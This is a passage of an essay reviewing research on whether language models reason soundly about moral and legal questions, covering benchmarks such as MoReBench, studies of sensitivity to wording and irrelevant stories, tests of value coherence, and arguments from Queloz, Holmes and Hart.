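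The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. In one, a technology reviewer called Emma receives a product that she finds poor and possibly harmful, and must decide whether to criticise it publicly. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 new cases from an unpublished collection. They removed morally loaded words, included irrelevant details and added professional philosophers to the respondents. There were 590 judges in the first experiment and 586 in the second. The table lists the models that differed significantly from the lay people:

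| Stage | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting morally relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 worse |
| Weighing them | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash worse |
| Connecting them to reasons | GPT-4o better | No difference |
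| Reaching an overall conclusion | Llama 3.3 better | No difference |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash better | Gemini 1.5 Flash better |

The differences were modest. Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from many paired comparisons. If two competitors' strengths differ by *d*, the stronger should win a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). GPT-4o led the lay people by 0.33 at spotting relevant features in the published cases, so judges should prefer its answer about 58% of the time. In the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed them by 0.35, so judges should prefer its answer about 41% of the time.

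Irrelevant detail is a natural explanation for the reversal, but the new cases also differed from the published ones in other ways. The new cases could not have been in the models' training data, whereas the published ones included the much-discussed story of Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he cannot afford. The published cases also contained more words indicating what was at stake. The experiments do not separate these possible causes. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how the best current models would do.

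The philosophers did no better than the lay people at any stage. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with these tasks, or it does and the judges, who had no such training, failed to notice, as the credentials problem would lead us to expect. If the judges did miss this, they could also have missed differences between the models.

### Marking answers against philosophers' criteria

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had experts decide in advance what a good answer should contain. The 53 experts had training or professional experience in moral philosophy, and about two thirds had doctorates. They wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each list. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to act. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for a critical fault.

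A language model, GPT-oss-120b, marks each answer by judging whether it meets each criterion. An answer earns credit for every desirable criterion it meets and every fault it avoids, and its score is the percentage of the available credit it earns. Chiu and colleagues found that the model's decisions matched those of human experts at least as well as the experts' decisions matched each other.

The final answers of 14 models scored between 63.4% and 77.6% on the 500 dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues made public. On average, the models satisfied 85% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but 65% of those about how considerations combine to support a conclusion.

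Human experts may not score higher than 70%. To check whether the criteria could be used to distinguish good reasoning from bad, Chiu and colleagues had experts write arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. The arguments meant to be of high quality averaged only 53% on the same formula, and a second set, which defended the opposite conclusions, averaged 55%. Most models wrote longer answers, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion, but length doesn't fully explain their higher scores. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.4% with answers averaging about 2,100 characters, well under 500 words. The comparison is rough because the experts wrote about far fewer dilemmas and had different instructions, but it makes it hard to treat the models' scores as evidence that they reason worse than philosophers.

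### One dilemma marked in two ways

Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* argues that the scores understate what models can do. An answer to a dilemma need not mention every relevant consideration, so omitting one does not show that the model would fail to recognise it. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task of writing criteria for marking other people's answers. They then used GPT-oss-120b to check whether the point of each human criterion appeared in each model's list of criteria.

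One dilemma in *MoReBench* concerns a research expedition in the Himalayas. The team has one chance this season to collect data that might help treat hypoxia, a lack of oxygen in the body. Near the summit, Alex, the most reliable climber, shows signs of altitude sickness. Alex's friend Maya, the team's physiologist, thinks she can monitor him and that they can go on. The leader has minutes to decide. The experts wrote 20 criteria, whose weights add up to 51 if we ignore the minus signs.

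Suppose a model advises the leader to turn back and gives good reasons, but leaves out four of the experts' points. Asked to write criteria instead, the same model remembers three of those four but does not think to penalise an answer that leaves Alex behind. The marks would be as follows:

| Human criterion | Weight | Credit for the answer | Credit for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that Alex is the strongest climber | +2 | 0 | 2 |
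| Considers that his illness may signal danger for the others | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Concedes that Maya seems to want to go on | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Concedes that going on may respect Maya's advocacy for Alex | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| The other 15 criteria | 38 in total | 38 | 38 |
| **Total out of 51** | | **41 (80%)** | **46 (90%)** |

The answer gets credit for not recommending that the team leave Alex behind, even if the idea never came up, while the list gets credit only if it names that mistake.

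Neither score depends on which course of action the answer recommends to the leader. An answer recommending that he push on could also score 80%, as long as it covered the same points and did not present pushing on as always correct. Chiu and colleagues intended this, because they chose dilemmas with more than one defensible conclusion. But a sound answer needs a conclusion that is at least reasonable, and these criteria mostly assess the reasoning around it.

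In a sample of 100 real dilemmas, the gap between the two scores was wider than in this example. GPT-5.4's answers scored 68.2%, but its lists covered 88.0% of the human criteria by weight. The figures were 70.9% and 89.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 71.9% and 83.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts'. But nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as offering actionable steps. The experts had slightly more extra points than the models about consequences, harms and benefits. In one dilemma, a journalist who loves a band must decide whether to write an admiring anniversary piece after credible allegations against its singer. Only the experts' list included the points that the other band members might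 be blameless and that someone else might write the piece anyway. Only GPT-5.4's list included the point that the journalist's devotion could bias the decision, and the suggestion to consult an editor.

### Whether the criteria were too narrow

Zhu and Lazar also think many of the experts' criteria were unfair. The experts were told that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. But for a dilemma about whether to take medication that a therapist recommends, one criterion required the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist with "an unclear path forward", a point that a good answer could easily omit.

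Small differences in wording also affected the marks. In another dilemma, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. The human criterion required an answer to assess honestly whether living in a dormitory room would be "suitable and humane" for such a big, energetic animal. GPT-5.4's criterion required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it. The marking model failed the same answer on the human criterion and passed it on GPT-5.4's.

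Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 human criteria for the public dilemmas and rewrite those that were too narrow, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. In the end, they changed 44% of the criteria. The same answers then scored 89.3% on average across 13 models, up from 70.9%.

This rise may be too large. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three models that Zhu and Lazar tried as checkers, and in a sample of 100 dilemmas all three rejected only 24% of the human criteria. GPT-5.4 also rejected about 31% of the criteria that models had written, so models wrote narrow criteria too.

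The rewritten criteria also became very easy to meet. Zhu and Lazar rescored three of the stronger models separately on the changed and unchanged criteria. These models satisfied about 59% of the changed criteria before the rewrite and 96% afterwards, but they satisfied only 87% of the unchanged criteria. If the rewritten criteria had been as demanding as the unchanged ones, the three models would have gained about 13 points instead of 17. So the original criteria probably were too narrow, but some of the improvement seems to come from making them too lenient.

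### What the small models' scores imply

Zhu and Lazar also had four much smaller models write criteria. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) captured 81.2% of the human content, and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the four models' own answers scored only 53.5% to 58.4%. On the public dilemmas, however, the answers of one small model, Gemma 3 (4 billion), scored almost as high as GPT-5.4's, with 69.7% against 70.2% by the original criteria and 89.0% against 89.9% by the rewritten ones.

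Zhu and Lazar suggest that models learn most of their moral knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training affects how well they select and organise it in an answer. This is plausible because someone who has read thousands of advice columns could list what matters in a friend's dilemma and still give muddled advice.

The test of writing criteria may also be too easy. The models had to produce at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, and a list that long will probably include general points about everyone affected, long-term consequences and alternative courses of action. Many human criteria might match one of these even if the model had understood little about the case. A simple check would be to compare the experts' criteria for the Himalayan dilemma with a model's list for the German shepherd dilemma. If that list captured, say, 60% of the human content, a score of 86% would be much less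 impressive.

Either way, the test is little use for comparing the best models, since a model small enough to run on a laptop does about as well. Weighing considerations is also a harder part of giving advice than listing them. The leader of the expedition probably knows already that Alex's safety matters and that the data are valuable, but he needs help deciding which matters more. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method does not fully test whether a model's recommendation follows from its weighing of the considerations.

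### Sharing people's values and applying principles

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most tests in this field measure how closely models agree with people's values and neglect whether they can apply moral principles correctly. They describe two tasks. The first is to predict how a given population would judge a moral question. The second is to reach a judgement and justify it by deriving it from a moral theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. A system could do either task without being able to do the other.

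A questionnaire might show that a model treats harm as morally important, but we still wouldn't know whether the model can work out what utilitarianism or Kantianism implies. Utilitarians and Kantians both care about harm, but utilitarians add up the harms to everyone affected, whereas Kantians will not use a person merely as a means, even to reduce the total.

This criticism clearly applies to Delphi, since its developers trained it to reproduce people's judgements. It also applies to the moral Turing test and the comparisons with Appiah, because their only standard was what the raters thought of the answers. It applies only partly to Kilov and colleagues, who tested whether models could find the relevant features of a case for themselves. Kierans and colleagues consider this a neglected part of moral reasoning. However, Kilov and colleagues still relied on lay people's preferences for the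 scores.

*MoReBench* does better, because experts set its criteria in advance. In its companion set of 150 examples, models must reason from one of five moral theories. Their final answers averaged 77% for Kantian ethics and 69% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on the rules that self-interested bargainers would accept. Kierans and colleagues still object that a low score cannot show whether a model misunderstood a principle or misapplied it, and that models may get credit for listing considerations without using them. The second objection applies more strongly to Zhu and Lazar's test, in which models write criteria but reach no verdict.

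Kierans and colleagues set a higher standard than sound advice requires. The woman with the concert ticket can get a sound answer from a wise grandmother who has no moral theory. But the answer's reasons must still support its conclusion, and a list of the points it mentions is weak evidence that they do.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In another experiment, Chiu and colleagues replaced this reasoning with an argument written by a human expert for each of 30 dilemmas. The three models they tested changed their choice in 81 to 92% of cases when the argument supported the other action, but in fewer than 10% when it supported the action they had already chosen. The written reasons therefore affect the verdict. Following a good argument for either conclusion may be fine when both are defensible, but a model that could be led as easily to the wrong conclusion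 in a clear case would be a dangerous adviser.

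## Whether the answers survive a change of wording or an unfamiliar case

If moral reasons produce a model's answers, a good argument or a morally relevant change to the case should be able to change them, but rewording the question should not. Sceptics who think a model has only learned how thoughtful answers sound expect its verdicts to change with the wording, while people who think it has the concept of wrongness expect them to depend on what is at stake. The reliability view makes no prediction, but its defenders need to know how often rewording a question reverses the answer, because one of two opposite answers must be wrong unless both options are defensible.

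### Reasoning and its facsimile

Haas and colleagues' roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is largely about how to test for this. The main difficulty it identifies is what they call the facsimile problem. As Freire and colleagues summarise it, it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that models gave advanced justifications for low-stage choices, and these justifications look like facsimiles of moral reasoning.

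Haas and colleagues want examiners to give models unfamiliar questions that imitation would lead them to answer wrongly. One of their examples, according to the UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother. This would happen if a man donated sperm so that his son and daughter-in-law could have a child. The description sounds like incest, which nearly everyone condemns, but nobody in the case has sex with a relative. Calling it incest would be a response to that resemblance rather than to the questions the case raises, such as what the family would tell the child or whether the older man could accept being only a grandfather.

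Moral questions are also difficult because many considerations bear on them at once, and whether one matters can depend on the others. Haas and colleagues call this moral multidimensionality. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. They therefore propose test questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, so an examiner can see which replacements change the answer.

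They also want examiners to ask each question in several formats. They cite a study in which models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list. This matters because many tests use multiple-choice questions, while people ask chatbots open ones. Liga and colleagues' experiments on attention heads suggest that models may use partly different internal processes to produce the two kinds of answer.

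The remaining problem is pluralism. The UAB Reporter explains that morality varies across cultures and areas of life, that no clever test can remove this variation, and that different cultures may need separate evaluations. Freire and colleagues describe pluralism as a property of the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a single stable one. If a model gives two different answers, an examiner therefore has to find out whether it adapted to a different culture, which may be proper, or only to different wording. Joshua May, one of the roadmap's co-authors, doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

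### Answers that depend on the form of the question

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models usually favoured doing nothing over acting, a tendency called omission bias, and did so more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", while people did not.

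If a model tends to say "no", its advice depends on how the question is worded. "Should I go to the concert?" and "Should I stay with the children?" are about the same choice, but the model is more likely to advise staying in answer to the first and going in answer to the second. The morally relevant facts are the same in both cases, so they can't justify the difference.

Omission bias is harder to assess because many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If a model's answers favour inaction more strongly than most people's do, they might reflect a stricter version of this belief. The models also gave more altruistic answers than people did in dilemmas about sharing and cooperating, so not every difference was for the worse.

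Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models gave different answers when the labels on the options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold, because those findings resulted partly from how researchers had presented the options.

### Irrelevant stories

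People's moral behaviour also responds to things that should not matter. In some experiments, people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Qwen3 (4 billion) and the much stronger GPT-4.1.

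They took 30 short stories from a psychological database, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out anything as serious as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties. They then put each story before a moral question, or in the model's general instructions, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed:

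| Questions | What the model had to do | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 680 dilemmas in which both actions break a moral rule | Choose an action | 10 to 21 percentage points |
| 500 everyday situations | Say whether the act is good, acceptable or wrong | 6 to 48 points |
| 250 quarrels that people described on Reddit | Say who, if anyone, was at fault | Up to 28 points |

Stories also affected answers to easy questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant story, Llama was on average 30 points less likely to choose the better action. A neutral story must have lowered that likelihood by at least 20 points, because no model was more than about 9 points less likely to choose well after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. The mood of the story mattered much more when Gemma judged everyday acts, which it was 53 points more likely to call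 wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one.

The probability of an answer can change without changing which answer is most likely. If the chance that a model advises someone to help the victim falls from 95% to 65%, that is still its most likely advice. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the model would give the worse advice about one time in three.

Qwen3's written reasoning suggests one way a story can affect a verdict. After a story about a roommate who did not care about cleanliness, its reasoning included the possibility that the user was in a bad mood and that this might influence her decision. The model had apparently switched from judging what the user should do to predicting what she would probably do. Pretraining rewards predicting what people will do, which differs from what they should do whenever they behave badly.

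Shaw and colleagues found that telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two of them. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made little difference on the easy questions. GPT-4.1 was consistently less affected than the three small models, so the largest effects are a poor guide to how a leading chatbot would respond.

### Finding the considerations

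Seth Lazar's research group reached a more favourable conclusion with some of the same stories. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant material stops models from finding the morally relevant features of a case. They had GPT-5.4 generate 1,000 short cases covering the five concerns of moral foundations theory in four settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. Eight models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4) listed the relevant features of each case.

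The models then repeated the task with irrelevant material added: one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, extra detail within the case, or a user's earlier, unrelated conversation with a chatbot. To compare the lists, the researchers used a separate network to convert each feature into a vector. They then matched each feature with the closest one in the other list and averaged the cosine similarities, so no human or model had to judge which list was better.

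Each model's lists for the same case, with and without the added material, had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86. As a baseline, Kilov and colleagues compared each model's lists for unrelated cases, which had a similarity between 0.57 and 0.69. All eight models scored well above their own baselines with every kind of added material. Another model, with only half a billion parameters, often did not, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

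However, the number of features often changed. Kilov and colleagues think that the models mostly divided up the same content differently, but they grant that the measure may be too coarse to detect a real moral change. For example, suppose that a model originally listed five features. Four have close matches in the new list, each with a similarity of 0.90, but the fifth has disappeared, and its nearest match scores only 0.60. The average is still 0.84, within the range the researchers found, even if the missing feature should have decided the case. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could score well by listing the same generic considerations every time.

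Even if every model found every feature, that would be compatible with Shaw and colleagues' result. A model may list the sister's plans and the lack of time both before and after reading about a foul smell, but give them less weight afterwards. People in a bad mood similarly notice the same facts as usual but judge more harshly. Researchers can't infer a model's verdict from its list of features, or the features it noticed from a one-letter verdict.

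Besides setting a different task, Kilov and colleagues used much stronger models and let them reason at length, whereas in some of Shaw and colleagues' tests the model had only three tokens for its answer. If the models' strength or time to reason explained the whole difference in results, the best models' verdicts would also be stable.

### Verdicts from stronger models

The answers often do not survive a change of wording or an unfamiliar case. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models as agents that had to decide whether to act. Three of them, GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, had consistently found the relevant features in Kilov and colleagues' study. In one scenario, an agent monitoring a chemical leak could intervene at once or wait for legal review. In another, it could recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly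 customer. In the last, it could tell a bank's prospective customer how the bank would use her data or send her a link to the privacy policy.

Both options are defensible in each scenario, so the researchers did not mark either as correct. They asked whether a model's choices met four conditions that they think any coherent moral policy must satisfy:

- Stability: rewording the situation, without changing anything morally relevant, should not change how often the model acts.
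- Monotonicity: as one consideration gets steadily stronger, the verdict may stay the same or flip, but it should not flip back.
- Decisiveness: the model should not give opposite verdicts on the same prompt about equally often.
- Pareto viability: if everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authorities permit it, the model should choose it.

A model's decisiveness is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over five levels of seriousness, where *p* is the share of trials at each level in which the model acts. It is 1 if the model always acts or never does, and 0 if it acts half the time. Monotonicity is the net change in *p* from the least to the most serious level, divided by the sum of the sizes of the changes from each level to the next, with a correction for chance. If a model acted in 10%, 40%, 70%, 60% and 90% of trials as seriousness increased, the changes would total 100 points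 and the net change would be 80, so it would score about 0.8.

The models did badly on stability. For eight of the nine, rewording at least one scenario at the same level of seriousness changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change was 97 points for GPT-5.4, 86 for GLM 5.1, 55 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the worst results from 15 combinations of scenario and seriousness for each model. Still, they make it unlikely that only weak models give unstable verdicts, and they support the explanation that finding considerations is easier than weighing them consistently.

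Monotonicity was much better. It fell below 0.9 in only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of trials when it cost a trivial amount and in 2% when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. Such a large and sensible response to a moral reason would be hard to explain if the model were reacting only to irrelevant features of the wording.

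A model can give stable answers and still be wrong, because it may stick to a verdict it should abandon. In the privacy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always told the customer how the bank would use her data. In some trials, the bank's lawyers said that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer said she would rather read the policy online. The model sometimes gave her the details anyway. It consistently favored openness but did not adjust when the usual reasons for openness no longer applied.

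Three scenarios are too few to rank the models, and Libert and colleagues do not try to. They also designed the scenarios to be close calls, where small changes have the most effect. They report a different pattern in an older test with a clear answer, in which an agent could trade illegally on inside information. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B were completely consistent, never making the illegal trade at any level of randomness the researchers allowed in the choice of words. DeepSeek V3.1 made it in 5% of trials with no randomness and in 53% with a moderate amount.

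Libert and colleagues offer two explanations of the instability. A model may have an underlying policy that superficial features of the prompt partly obscure, or it may have no policy beyond its responses to particular wordings. If the first explanation is right, asking the same question in many ways and taking the most common answer should reveal the underlying policy. If the second is right, the most common answer would only reflect the choice of wordings.

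In a close case, an unstable model can still give an answer that is sound in the ordinary sense, because either verdict is defensible and the model may give good reasons for the one it reaches. But if different wording would have reversed the verdict, those reasons were not enough to produce it, so the verdict does not indicate that the reasons on that side are stronger.

### Filling gaps in what a model has learned

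Rewording tests a model on a case it may already know. A model faces a different problem when nothing in its training text settles the case. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome gaps and errors in their training text because the world contains a "relatively simple web of truth" into which lies do not fit. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) accepts this for many subjects but doubts that it holds for ethics.

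Truths are systematic, in Queloz's sense, if they are consistent and also support one another, so that some of them can be inferred from others. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Imagine a noughts-and-crosses grid, empty except for an x in the middle square of the left-hand column. All of the following are true:

1. There is exactly one x.
2. It is not in the first row.
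3. It is not in the third row.
4. It is not in the second column.
5. It is not in the third column.
6. It is not on a diagonal.
7. It is not in the square where the third column meets the second row.

Someone who never learned the fifth truth could work it out from the others. The first three put the x in the second row, and the seventh rules out the square where that row meets the third column, so the x is not in the third column. The truths can also expose an error. If an unreliable source says that the x is in the top row, the third, fourth and fifth truths would put it in the top left-hand corner, but the sixth rules that out because the corner is on a diagonal. Queloz compares this to how a detective sees through witnesses who have agreed on a false story, because sooner or later the story contradicts something she has established.

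A language model could in principle use the same kind of inference to go beyond its training text and correct it. Queloz thinks current training encourages this only indirectly. People who rank answers tend to mark down replies that contradict themselves, but a model can produce a consistent reply without drawing on everything else it has learned.

### Where values conflict

Queloz's doubts about ethics come from value pluralism, which he associates especially with Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, not one master value such as utility. They think some of these values are incompatible, such as liberty and equality or truthfulness and kindness, so that we cannot have more of one without less of the other. They also think we have no common unit for measuring what we gain and lose in such trade-offs, and no general rule about which value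 takes priority. They therefore see no reason to expect truths about values to fit together as truths about geography do.

Suppose a model has learned from its training text that a doctor should tell a patient she is seriously ill, even though it will upset her, and that a dinner guest should not tell his host the food was dull. The text doesn't cover whether to tell a friend that the novel he has spent ten years writing is no good. In Rescher's grid, the missing truth could be worked out from the remaining ones. But here the doctor should put honesty first and the guest should put kindness first, and there is no fixed way to weigh the two that the model could apply to the novelist.

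Conflicts between values also don't reveal errors, because "honesty requires me to tell him" and "kindness requires me to keep quiet" can both be true. If two statements about the position of the x conflict, at least one is false and we drop it. But Queloz points out that a value we override in a conflict remains as regret, or as a reason to apologise.

Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model trained on a large collection of values, rights and duties connected with everyday situations. Given a lie that would protect a friend's feelings, it lists considerations such as honesty and the friend's well-being, and estimates how relevant each one is. He thinks this is useful and accepts that models are already far better than people at generating possibly relevant considerations. But he believes even a model like this cannot rely on a system of moral truths to make up for omissions in its training text,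 and he concludes that people cannot leave their practical deliberation to such models.

### How much order pluralism leaves

Even if pluralism is right and honesty and kindness have no common measure, a model still has a fair amount of order to learn, because two cases with the same morally relevant features must get the same verdict. If it is wrong to cancel on a sister who has no time to find anyone else, it is also wrong to cancel on a brother in the same position. A model given only the first case can extend the verdict to the second, as long as it treats the relative's sex as irrelevant.

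Some cases can also be compared without knowing how much one consideration counts against another. If a woman may break a promise to look after the children to visit a friend with a broken leg, she may also break it to visit a friend who is dying, provided that everything else is the same. If she may not break it to see her favourite band, she may not break it to see a band she likes less. A few verdicts can settle many other cases in this way, although some cases in between will remain undecided.

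The reasons behind a verdict also carry over to new cases. The patient needs the truth because she has to make decisions about treatment, whereas little depends on whether the host knows what his guest thought of dinner. The novelist is more like the patient if he is about to quit his job to write a sequel, and more like the host if he is eighty and wrote the book for his grandchildren. This comparison gives a model a basis for its answer other than guessing, though it doesn't measure honesty against kindness. It also shows why a model needs to grasp the reasons for a verdict as well as the verdict.

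Some pluralists would resist even this. On the particularist view that Jonathan Dancy defends, a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, so a model could not assume that honesty always counts in favour. This makes the order more complicated but doesn't remove it. A model can learn, for example, to take into account that a surprise party requires a lie. Queloz himself thinks that moral truths are largely asystematic, not that they have no order at all.

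Experiments partly support his view. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements with people's on detailed real dilemmas. The models' judgements matched people's where people largely agreed, but did not reflect the range of people's judgements where they disagreed, and drew on a narrower set of values. Prompting the models to consider a wider range of values greatly reduced the difference, so it seems they could use the other values but did not do so unprompted. These results do not show that the values were incommensurable, since people can also disagree because some of them are mistaken.

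*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the models rather than to ethics. It argues that AI systems can reproduce and interpolate but struggle to recombine what they know systematically, because nothing in their architecture requires them to. If so, the problem Queloz noticed is one instance of a general weakness, and models should have similar trouble in subjects whose truths do form a system. That is hard to reconcile with their ability to complete long mathematical proofs, so Queloz seems right that ethics presents a difficulty of its own.

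But his argument does not explain why wording matters. A conflict between openness and an employer's instructions may explain why a model has no settled answer, but not why its answer depends on how the question is phrased. A thoughtful person who found the case equally difficult would recognize it as the same case in either wording.

### Cycles and ladders

Researchers can give a model many pairs of options and check whether its moral judgements fit together. One requirement is transitivity. If a model judges lying worse than gossiping, and gossiping worse than being late, it should judge lying worse than being late. Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so the test has to allow for slips. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies several standards to five models' choices between violations of different moral concerns. On a weak standard, at least half of the choices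 between each pair must fit a single ranking, and on a strict one at least nine tenths must. A model that picked the same option 60% of the time could pass the weak standard but would fail the strict one. Earlier research found that people's moral judgements are transitive when the test allows suitably for slips.

If pluralists are right, an intransitive set of choices is not always a mistake. Queloz discusses Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A career in philosophy might be on a par with one in consulting, and remain so if the philosophy job paid slightly more. Someone could then make three choices that are each reasonable but together form a circle: consulting over the better-paid philosophy job, the better-paid philosophy job over the worse-paid one, and the worse-paid philosophy job over consulting.

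A fairer test for a pluralist strengthens a single reason step by step, so it requires no trade-off between values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports such a test, called a parametric ladder. A ladder about promises might begin with a sister who would be slightly inconvenienced and end with one who would lose her job. Seven steps give 21 pairs, and a model with orderly values should prefer the step nearer the same end of the ladder in every pair. A model could fail this test even if its choices were transitive, because it could rank the seven steps consistently but in a senseless order.

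GLM-4.5 Base, a model without post-training, showed strict monotonicity on only 10% of the test. If a ladder counts as strictly monotonic only when all 21 choices are in order, a model that gets each choice right 90% of the time, independently, will get a whole ladder right only about 11% of the time (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). With 95% accuracy on each choice, the figure rises to 34%. A low score can therefore come from a model that has mostly learned the right order but makes occasional mistakes. GLM-4.5 Base's choices also passed a test of statistical predictability 99% of the time, which would be very unlikely if it were choosing at random.

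But slips don't fully explain the failures in *Incoherent Values?*, which were concentrated in certain areas. General imprecision would have spread them more evenly. The paper raises the possibility that the models faithfully reproduce contradictions in what people have written. If so, the models are incoherent where their training text is, and their answers predict human writing accurately but are a poor basis for moral advice.

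Reasoning before answering made the models more coherent, but it helped most where they were already partly coherent and least where they were most incoherent. This suggests that reasoning brings out coherence the model has already learned rather than creating it. Someone with an unusual problem may therefore gain little by asking a model to think for longer, unless the problem resembles ones the model already judges fairly coherently.

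## Answers to legal questions

Law seems to need normative concepts less than ethics does. Legislatures and courts write down much of what settles a legal question, so a system might find the answer in a statute without considering whether the answer is just. Legal formalists think judges should decide cases by the applicable rule or precedent alone. Surden (2024) writes in *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* that the most ambitious formalists imagined laws that a machine could apply without human judgement. Whether a language model could do this depends partly on what law is, which legal philosophers dispute.

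### Law as prediction

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's account of law suits a language model best. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked his readers to look at law as a bad man would, who cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to keep his money and stay out of prison. For Holmes, a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for acting in a certain way. A duty to keep a contract, for example, is a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

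If Holmes is right, an adviser could give sound legal answers without any concept of justice. The patient who asks a chatbot whether her doctor was negligent would be asking whether a court would make the doctor pay damages. To predict that, the model would have to track what judges consider reasonable care, but it would not need its own view of what is reasonable.

Developers train language models to predict text rather than rulings. Much of the legal text they learn from consists of judges' published reasons, which may differ from what actually led the judges to their decisions. A model could therefore learn the published reasons perfectly and still be bad at predicting decisions.

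### The participant's point of view

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that prediction leaves out how people use rules. Someone who watches a road junction without knowing that there are traffic laws could notice that cars nearly always stop at a red light, and she could predict this as she might predict rain from dark clouds. But the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop, and they criticise anyone who drives through it. Hart said she takes an external point of view of the rule, while drivers who accept it take an internal one.

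Hart's objection is particularly strong for judges. A judge who wonders what the law requires wants a reason to decide one way or the other, and a prediction of her own decision does not give her one. On his account, a client might learn from a text predictor what to expect in court, but the predictor could not do a judge's job unless it used rules as reasons.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, similarly argues that AI judges would be undesirable even if they accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide, because their predictions would come from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Like Semler's argument about human raters, this one depends on what the trained network has learned to respond to, which cannot be inferred just from how it was trained.

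A legal adviser needs less than a judge does. Joseph Raz pointed out that people can say what a rule requires without accepting it. A meat eater may tell his vegetarian friend that she shouldn't eat a dish because it contains meat. He speaks from her point of view without sharing it, and lawyers often speak about the law in the same way. A chatbot could do this too if it grasped what a rule gives people reason to do. Hare's suggestion that the amoralist uses "wrong" only in inverted commas is much less of a problem in law, because a client wants to know what her country's law requires, whatever her adviser thinks of it.

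### Hard cases

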